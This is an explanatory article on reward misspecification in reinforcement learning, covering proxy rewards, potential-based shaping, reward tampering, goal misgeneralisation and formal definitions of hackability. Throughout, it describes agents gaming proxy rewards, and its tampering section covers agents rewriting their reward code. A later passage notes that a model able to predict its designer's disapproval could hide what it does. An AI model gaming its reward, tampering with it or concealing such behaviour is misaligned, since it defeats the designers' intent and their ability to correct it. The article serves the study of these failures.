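# Reward misspecification, reward hacking and inverse reward design

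## Reward functions and the designer's intention

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function that a designer gives an artificial agent and the behaviour that the designer wants. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The true reward is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the designer wants. Designers almost never manage to write it down, so they give the agent a proxy reward instead. The two often agree well enough, but when they do not, the agent may earn a high proxy reward through behaviour that would score lower under the true reward. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. One response is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of the same name. In this approach, the agent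 treats the proxy as evidence about the designer's aim rather than as a definition of it.

### States, policies and return

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function that assigns numbers to states, and a horizon (the number of steps before the episode ends). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

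A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. The return of a policy is the average total reward it collects in an episode. When a task has no fixed end, designers usually multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. An optimal policy has the highest return. These definitions take the reward function as given, and learning algorithms run the same way wherever it came from.

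Many designers, and most of the theory of inverse reward design, write the reward as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory $\xi$. With features $\phi(\xi)$ and weights $w$, the reward is

$$r(\xi; w) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a garden, and its reward is a weighted sum of two features, minutes of travel and metres of lawn driven over. The direct route takes 4 minutes and crosses 3 metres of lawn. The gravel path takes 7 minutes and crosses none. With weights of −1 per minute and −2 per metre, the direct route scores −10 and the gravel path −7, so the robot takes the gravel path. If the lawn weight is −0.5 instead, the direct route scores −5.5 and the robot takes that. Multiplying both weights by ten changes neither choice. As Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*,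 only the direction of the weight vector matters for linear rewards.

In this garden, the robot takes the same route with any lawn penalty above one point per metre, so a designer who tests it here cannot tell a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 200. In a garden where the gravel path takes an hour, the robot would cross the grass with a penalty of 2 but not with a penalty of 200.

### The reward design problem

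Choosing a reward function is itself an optimisation problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave it a formal statement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later adopted it in a four-part form. The designer has a true reward $r^*$; a world model $\tilde M$, which is a Markov decision process without its reward; a menu $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxy rewards that she could write; and an agent model $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$, which predicts the trajectories that the agent will produce under each proxy. The best proxy is the one whose predicted behaviour scores highest on the true reward:

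$$\arg\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r^*(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\,\big]$$

This formula uses the true reward only to evaluate the results. The best proxy does not have to resemble the true reward, and for a limited agent it often should differ.

The 2009 paper showed this with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards the true reward, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that outperformed the best one based only on eating also penalised thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. Much larger penalties kept the animal drinking when it should have been eating.

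A second experiment found a larger effect using a reward with two features. It appears in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors and looks for worms. It cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The first feature is 1 when the bird has just eaten. The second is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it is high for moves the bird has not made recently.

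| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best proxy found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received the true reward did far worse than one moving at random. Its planning method treated what the bird could see as the complete state of the world, so its learned model kept predicting food in places where the bird had found food before, and the bird got stuck. The best proxy gives nearly seven times as much reward for a fully novel move as for a worm. It badly misdescribes what the designer wants, but it led the bird to explore the corridors systematically.

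Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how far this depends on the agent's weakness by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. A proxy reward helped at intermediate depths. At a depth of eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, no proxy could improve on the true reward. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that the same holds generally, and that the case for giving an agent goals other than the designer's weakens as the agent becomes less limited.

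In these experiments the designer departs from the true reward on purpose, not by mistake. She knows the true reward, simulates the agent under thousands of candidate rewards, and counts the worms it eats. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the same four parts but make the designer the limited one. She chooses a proxy reward that works approximately well in the training environment, meaning the situations she had in mind or tested in, but the agent then meets a situation she did not consider. Inverse reward design infers from her choice which true rewards could explain it.

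### Why designers use proxies

Even a careful designer with a capable agent usually has to use a proxy for the real goal. The goal may be achieved too rarely for an agent to learn from it, or it may be hard to state exactly, like an appropriately polite tone in conversation. In other cases, a person could recognise success, but judging it at every step of training would be impractical.

In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is too rare to serve as the only reward. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. This can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent never wins. A reward for winning alone would therefore be zero on every run, and the learning algorithm would have nothing to learn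 from.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) turned the game NetHack into a testbed for reinforcement learning and proposed the in-game score as a measure of progress. The score rises with dungeon depth, monsters killed, gold collected and knowledge of magical items. The paper called the score a sensible proxy but added that maximising it would probably not be enough to win, and that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible.

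A 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested this with 631 submissions. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so median score decided the ranking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reports that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" in the early levels, killing monsters over and over instead of heading for the amulet.

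The organisers' account complicates that story a little. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) does report finalists that stayed on the top levels, and links this to a very high rate of death by starvation, since an agent that does not explore runs out of food. But it describes the restriction as intentional. Ranking by the median gave entrants a reason to protect their weakest characters, and staying near the surface did so. The top three entries were also hand-coded programs rather than trained ones. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes how the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until the character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. Human programmers responding to the same score therefore produced some of this behaviour, which makes the competition weaker evidence about learning algorithms than the retelling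 suggests.

The NetHack score is a proxy that tracks skill over a wide range. Hambro and colleagues report an average of 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000 winning human games, against a median of 5,300 for the best competition entry. The relation is weakest among agents that optimise the score directly. *MaestroMotif* (2024) tested score-maximising agents on navigation and interaction tasks and found that a high score did not match what the NetHack community values in play. Researchers have kept using the score because they lack a better signal. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses it for training, but its main measure of performance is a separate progress metric from *BALROG*.

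Where a proxy comes from affects how it goes wrong. Some proxies are formulas written by hand, such as the robot's penalty per metre of lawn. The NetHack score is also hand-written, but its designers wrote it for human players, who already knew that the goal was to win. Even a careful formula can only include what a sensor or program can measure. In Shi and Knox's example of a car journey, "minimise collisions" becomes a limit on peak acceleration or jerk, and passenger comfort becomes a satisfaction rating.

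A learned reward is a model fitted to people's judgements. Commonly, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, and the model learns to predict such choices. This method is attractive because nobody has to write a formula for the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that for many tasks the formula would be too complex to write. They also note that when an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly, its behaviour alone does not show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to maximise it.

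A test-based reward comes from a program that checks the outcome, for example by running a test suite on computer code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Developers widely use such rewards to train language models. A grader is anything that scores a language-model agent's work, whether a test suite, another program or a second model. Tests take few resources to run and produce the same result each time, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to check.

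### Adding guidance without changing the goal

When an agent would rarely reach its goal, designers often keep the reward for reaching it and add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer, where a bonus for getting the ball produces an agent that vibrates against it and never tries to score.

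In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory of shaping, Klassen (2016) gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each forward-and-back pair therefore adds 1 to the total reward, so without discounting the agent always gains by repeating the pair once more before it reaches the goal.

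The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. Then let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be the change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3, then a step back lowers it by 3. The step forward now earns 2 and the step back loses 4, for a net loss of 2, the same as before the designer added anything.

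The general argument is short. Along a trajectory, each potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, so the intermediate terms cancel. With discounting over an endless task, or with a final state of potential zero, all that remains is $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to

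$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

and because the subtracted term is the same for every action, the best action stays the best. The identity holds for every policy and not only for the optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for a designer who knows nothing further about the environment, this is the only form of bonus that carries the guarantee.

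A good potential approximates the best return obtainable from each state, so the agent has little left to learn. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using $\Phi$ as the agent's initial value estimate. In robotics, however, most successful projects have used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot.

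Potential-based shaping could not have helped the worm-eating bird. The bird's own planning did not produce useful behaviour from the true reward, so it needed a bonus that changed its behaviour permanently. Singh and colleagues make the same objection to potential-based shaping in general, arguing that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach it. The theorem also does not help a designer who starts from the wrong reward. Shaping preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward function she adds the potential to, so if that function is a proxy that ranks the wrong behaviour first, a well-chosen potential only helps the agent learn that behaviour sooner.

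## Reward hacking and the failures it is confused with

Behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess. If it switches the camera off, it earns every point while the office stays dirty. If it jams in a doorway with spilled coffee in view, the office is just as dirty, but the robot earns no points, so this failure is not reward hacking.

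Several other failures, and some successes, produce behavior that looks much like reward hacking. A designer who confuses them may rewrite a correct reward or keep training an agent on a wrong one.

### Origin of the terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field much of this vocabulary. It sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write the wrong objective, have the right one but find it impractical to check often, or write the right one and train the agent badly. The paper listed negative side effects and reward hacking under wrong objectives. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot that hides messes under something it cannot see through, or makes new messes so that it can earn more by cleaning them up.

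They also argued that such faults have general causes beyond careless design. A cleaning robot's sensors show only part of the office. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop doing so once an agent maximises the measure. For example, a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Some physical device also has to compute the reward, and an agent might be able to tamper with that device.

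A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several of these problems into small test worlds. In each world, the agent receives a reward but never sees a second function, the performance function, which stands in for the true reward. A failure is a specification problem if the reward and performance functions differ, and a problem with the agent's robustness if they agree.

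The name "specification gaming" spread through a public list of 30 examples that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind posted in April 2018. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) counted about 60 examples and defined the behaviour as one that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By "specification" they meant the training environment as well as the reward.

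Usage has since become looser. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking in both cause and remedy, and treating the two as synonyms obscures this.

### The corrupt-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put several kinds of faulty reward into one formal model. They started from an ordinary Markov decision process with a true reward $r^*(s)$ for each state $s$ and added a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

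$$\tilde r(s) = C_s\big(r^*(s)\big)$$

In states where the reward works properly, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ maps every true reward there to the maximum of 1. The same model covers a racing boat that scores points by circling instead of finishing the race, and an agent that takes over its reward channel. In each case, some states have a high observed reward and a low true reward.

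The model also shows how little an agent can learn from a reward that might be wrong in any way. A world with true rewards $r^*(s)$ between 0 and 1 has a mirror world with true rewards $1 - r^*(s)$ and a corruption function that undoes the flip, $C'_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world.

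Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals any policy could collect in the first world. The agent falls short of the best policy by $M - G$ there. In the mirror, the best total is $t - m$, so the shortfall is $G - m$. The two shortfalls add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. For example, if $t = 100$, $M = 100$ and $m = 0$, an agent that collects 80 in the first world falls 20 short there and 80 short in the mirror. Everitt and colleagues call this a "No Free Lunch" theorem. In their example, the robot cannot tell which of its rewards is false, the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

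An agent therefore needs some assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward. The assumption that the two never differ by much fails in all of the paper's examples. The paper's positive results instead assume that some states are known to be safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt, whereas inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose the proxy because it worked in the training environment.

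### Reward tampering

Switching off a camera and circling a racecourse both fit the corrupt-reward model, but many researchers want to distinguish them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent may alter the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its code or forging the feedback that trains it, or it may alter the information that the function receives. The test is whether the reward process still works as its designer built it, on the information she meant it to have. The boat's score counter still does, so the boat is not tampering when it circles the racecourse. A bug in some versions of *Super Mario* lets a player run arbitrary code through a sequence of moves, and an agent that used it to set its own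 score would be tampering.

The question is harder when people are part of the reward process. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users. It could give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The nudge changes the standard by which users judge the system, but ordinary advice also changes what people want, and there is no clear line between such a nudge and ordinary advice.

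In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) object more generally that the distinction between tampering and reward hacking is "somewhat imprecise", and they treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. If the state records the effects of tampering, such as a covered lens or an altered line of code, then a reward function could in principle penalise every state in which tampering has happened. A function that doesn't do this is incomplete in the same way as a racing score that omits finishing the race. On this view, the corrupted reward is the proxy and the uncorrupted reward is the true reward.

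The argument is mathematically sound, but it works only if the state records the tampering and the reward function is still intact to evaluate it. A penalty for overwriting the reward function has no effect once the agent has overwritten the function that contains it. For agents that plan ahead, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the plan before the agent carries it out. The distinction therefore still helps an engineer choose a repair. A better formula can fix the racing score, but preventing tampering may also require protecting the machine that runs the formula.

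### Negative side effects

A side effect is harm that the reward function leaves out. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot earns reward for carrying a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot gains by breaking it if that saves even a little time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but she would also need penalties for damaging the walls, electrical sockets and everything else in the room.

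To distinguish a side effect from reward hacking, it helps to ask whether the unwanted behaviour accompanied the task or replaced it. The box still arrives, whereas the robot with its camera off never cleans. A case from nuclear fusion fits neither description neatly. Dharna and colleagues recount how a learned controller kept the plasma in a reactor stable, as its reward required, by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The strain was a side effect in that the controller did its task and the reward omitted mechanical strain, but it also came from the method the controller used to earn that reward.

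The definition of reward hacking compares only the proxy return and the true return, so a side effect counts as hacking whenever the harm is bad enough to give the behaviour a low true return. The term "side effect" then describes how the proxy went wrong, by leaving out the harm, rather than a separate kind of outcome.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also pursue the wrong aim after training on the right reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* describes an agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. When the two no longer coincided, the agent still went to the end of the level.

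Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a more striking case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost some for each wrong one. In training, it shared the world with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past every obstacle, kept losing reward, and did far worse than a policy of random moves. It could have detected the mistake, because it could observe its own past rewards.

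Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward, in the situation where it occurred, separates this failure from reward misspecification. Following the anti-expert scores badly, so the reward was right and the agent learned something else. The delivery robot with too small a lawn penalty also goes wrong in a garden its designer never tested, but its written reward scores the route across the grass highest, so the fault is in the reward.

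These failures have different remedies. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned it a reward. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem without any change to the reward.

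The test is hard to apply when nobody knows what the training reward would have been. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would make the feedback wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with each other on such questions. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right. Both faults can also occur together if an agent is trained on a flawed reward and then generalises badly from it.

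### Incompetence

In the sphere experiment, the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure, which usually shows up as a low proxy return and behaviour that no other aim would explain. The worm-eating bird that got stuck in its corridors while receiving the true reward was also a capability failure.

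Some exploits are poor ways to maximise the proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe a *Minecraft* agent that found a glitch in the crafting menu. An item would appear in the agent's inventory and trigger the reward for obtaining it, although the agent hadn't made anything. The item was useless, so the agent could not build the better tools that would have increased its total return. Calling this a hack is reasonable, provided that "high proxy return" means high compared with what the agent actually accomplished, not the highest return available.

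Greater competence reduces some of these failures but can worsen others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and the reward. A better model of the world makes the agent less clumsy, but if its model of the reward is biased, the same improvement can make the outcome worse because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

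### Move 37

A system can surprise people without anything having gone wrong. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make that type of move only on the third or fourth. According to AlphaGo's developer David Silver, in an account reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind colleagues in London, recalls that their commentator stopped short, then spent some time trying to explain the move. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since adopted ideas from its play.

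AlphaGo's Move 37 was a success because the designers wanted to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. For other tasks, the test is whether the designer would still accept the result once she understood how the agent got it. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end is a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it, because the reward measured the height of the brick's underside. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Both came from a search for high reward, and a safeguard that blocked every unfamiliar action would also have blocked Move 37.

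In some cases, whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. One research team wanted to collect as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid, classified by how long each foot touched the ground. When they removed the rule that ended a run if the robot fell, it fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. This motion is a discovery for a team cataloguing gaits, but it would be a hack if the designer needed the robot to walk.

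### Flawed rewards and leaky environments

Researchers also classify reward hacking by whether the loophole is in the reward or the environment. With a flawed reward, the agent follows the rules but the scoring is wrong. In a leaky environment, the scoring may be reasonable, but a bug or a missing constraint lets the agent avoid the task. Dharna and colleagues organise their collection this way but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

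Two of their cases show why. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area at first had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area, fixing both the environment and the reward. In a *StarCraft II* combat benchmark, agents learned to leave the zone in which they controlled their units, because the game's built-in program then took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked, so the case is listed under leaky environments. Dharna and colleagues note that it would have been listed under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

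An exploit requires a trajectory that the environment allows and the proxy reward scores highly, so a designer can prevent it by changing either the environment or the proxy. Whether the failure is classed as an environment fault or a reward fault therefore depends more on which one she changes than on what the agent did. In the reward design problem, both faults can come from a gap in the designer's world model, such as the omission of the endless field or the helpful built-in program.

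### Whether the agent must know the intention

An agent can hack its reward without knowing what the designer meant, although the words "hacking" and "gaming" suggest that it knows and evades it. Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing returns under two reward functions, without reference to what the agent knows. The fusion controller had no information about mechanical strain, and its developer Martin Riedmiller said it had no notion of whether a way of earning reward was a bug or was intended. Everitt and colleagues, quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", also allow in their 2019 paper that an agent might come to tamper without advanced causal reasoning.

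An agent may know what its designer intended and still act on the proxy. Language models learn a great deal about human norms from text, yet Dharna and colleagues conclude that they still hack rewards. An agent that can predict its designer's disapproval can also hide what it does, and Shah and colleagues expect the worst cases of misgeneralisation to involve such deception. But the knowledge must then exist somewhere in the model, where researchers might detect it or train another model to reveal it. The fusion controller had no such knowledge, and an agent like that would first need a way to work out what its designer wanted.

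## When a reward can be hacked: two formal definitions

Before training an agent, a designer would like to know whether her proxy reward is safe to optimise. The informal definition of reward hacking is too loose for this, because "scores badly on the true reward" doesn't specify how badly or compared with what. Researchers have proposed two exact definitions. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward ever rank two policies in opposite order. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call it hacking when an agent that optimises the proxy does worse on the true reward than a base policy, meaning a known, ordinary way of behaving. Almost every proxy is hackable under the first definition, but far fewer are under the second.

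### The ranking definition

Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. A true reward $r^*$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi, r^*) > J(\pi', r^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, \tilde r) < J(\pi', \tilde r)$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so an unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to policies whose returns differ under the true reward, or different returns to policies whose returns are equal under it.

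Skalse and colleagues compare pairs of policies to avoid assuming anything about the route training takes. A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies that tends towards higher proxy return, but it may jump to new behaviour or stop well short of the best policy. If the rewards are unhackable, no step that raises the proxy return can lower the true return.

Two cases meet this condition but are uninteresting. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one of them may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. A trivial proxy is unhackable but useless, because the agent can learn nothing from it and it does not discourage bad behavior. The important question is whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

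### A robot with three rooms to clean

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot decides whether to clean each of three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. This gives eight policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. A reward is a list of three numbers, one per room in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Choices in opposite order | Hackable? |
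|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen | Yes |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None | No |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone | Yes |

In the top two rows, the designer values all the rooms equally but forgets to reward some of them. If she forgets only the kitchen, no conflict arises, because the kitchen is worth no more than any single room that the proxy still counts. If she also forgets the bedroom, the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and the bedroom and kitchen together earn none, although their true values are 1 and 2, respectively.

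In the bottom two rows, she rewards all the rooms equally although she values them differently. The proxy gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen. This ranking is right when the kitchen is worth 2, since the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together, but wrong when the kitchen is worth 3. She can't tell these cases apart without knowing the true weights, and if she could state those, she wouldn't need a proxy.

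An unhackable proxy can still produce a poor result. Under [1, 1, 0], a robot that never enters the kitchen earns the maximum.

Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, simplification, in which the proxy may turn strict preferences into ties but must keep every tie in the true reward. Replacing [1, 1.5, 2] with [1, 1, 1] is a simplification. Dropping the kitchen from [1, 1, 1] produces an unhackable proxy but not a simplification, because it breaks a tie. The true reward gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 2 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the proxy gives 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

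### Why randomised policies make almost every proxy hackable

The safe rows in the table are safe only because the robot has eight fixed choices. Suppose its true reward is [1, 1, 1], its proxy is [1, 1, 0], and it may also choose among the eight at random. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans the whole house one day in six, and otherwise does nothing, has a true return of 1/2 and a proxy return of 1/3. The second robot scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is now hackable.

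The same thing happens in every environment because return depends on behaviour in a very simple way. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. Skalse and colleagues leave it out and call the result "visit counts", but this rescales all returns equally and changes no ranking. With the factor included, return is a weighted sum:

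$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

If a robot spends 90% of its discounted time on gravel, where the reward is 1, and 10% on a lawn, where the reward is −5, its return is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The return is linear in these shares of time, called the occupancy measure, so mixing two policies mixes their returns in the same proportion.

A short proof uses this fact. Suppose a true reward and a proxy reward are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of all policies, including those that toss a coin at the start of an episode and act on the result. Then some policy must be best under both rewards. To find one, pick the policy with the highest proxy return among those with the highest true return. Any policy with a higher proxy return would have a lower true return, which would make the rewards hackable. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both.

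Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Both of its returns rise linearly as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true return as $\pi_\alpha$ for exactly one $\alpha$, and the same proxy return as $\pi_\beta$ for exactly one $\beta$. If $\alpha < \beta$ and $\delta$ is halfway between them, then $\pi_\delta$ has a higher true return than $\pi$ but a lower proxy return, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out $\alpha > \beta$. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. For the robot that cleans only the kitchen, $\alpha$ is 1/3 and $\beta$ is 0, and the halfway point is the one day in six used above.

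Apart from trivial rewards, this leaves only proxies that are equivalent to the true reward. A designer may multiply the true reward by a positive number or add a potential-based shaping bonus, but any other non-trivial proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

The agent has to remember the result of the coin toss for the rest of the episode. But many learning algorithms produce stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. For example, an agent in a hallway could toss a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right", then keep going in that direction. Under a stationary policy that mixes the two, the agent would choose again at every step and move back and forth.

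Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues also covers stationary policies. Any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards are equivalent on a set of policies that contains an open set. A set is open if the agent can change all its action probabilities slightly, in any direction, and still have a policy in the set. The proof represents each policy by its occupancy measure, which is a point in space. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so all policies with the same true return as a given policy in the open set lie on a flat surface through its point, and all those with the same proxy return lie on another. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and between them is a wedge where the true return is higher and the proxy return lower. The open set contains a policy in this wedge, however narrow the wedge is, so the rewards are hackable. They can be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both returns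 rise on the same side.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only competent agents. The policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open set, and so do the policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. However, the theorem does not put a lower limit on the damage, and the two policies in the wrong order may differ by a negligible amount.

### Finite sets of policies and a correction

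The result changes when the agent has only finitely many policies, as the robot did at first. Skalse and colleagues proved that some unhackable proxy is then neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their Theorem 2 required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this is not quite enough. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not all lie on a single line.

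A set of two policies shows why. If the true reward ranks A above B, a proxy must either rank them the same way (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or give both the same return (trivial). The same is true of any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line, because the difference in return between any two of them is a multiple of one number. If that number is zero, all the policies tie.

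The proof by Skalse and colleagues works as intended when there are at least three policies that are not on a line. It gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict preference. Since returns change continuously, any two policies that the true reward ranks differently must tie before their order reverses. At the first tie, the reward no longer distinguishes at least two such policies, but it has not reversed any preference, so it is unhackable and not equivalent to the original. The condition on the policies guarantees a path on which they never all tie at once.

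*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* rightly describes the correction as minor. A more serious practical limit is that the theorem's construction starts from the true reward, which the designer does not have. The guarantee also does not apply when training can adjust the agent's action probabilities continuously, because the agent then has infinitely many policies.

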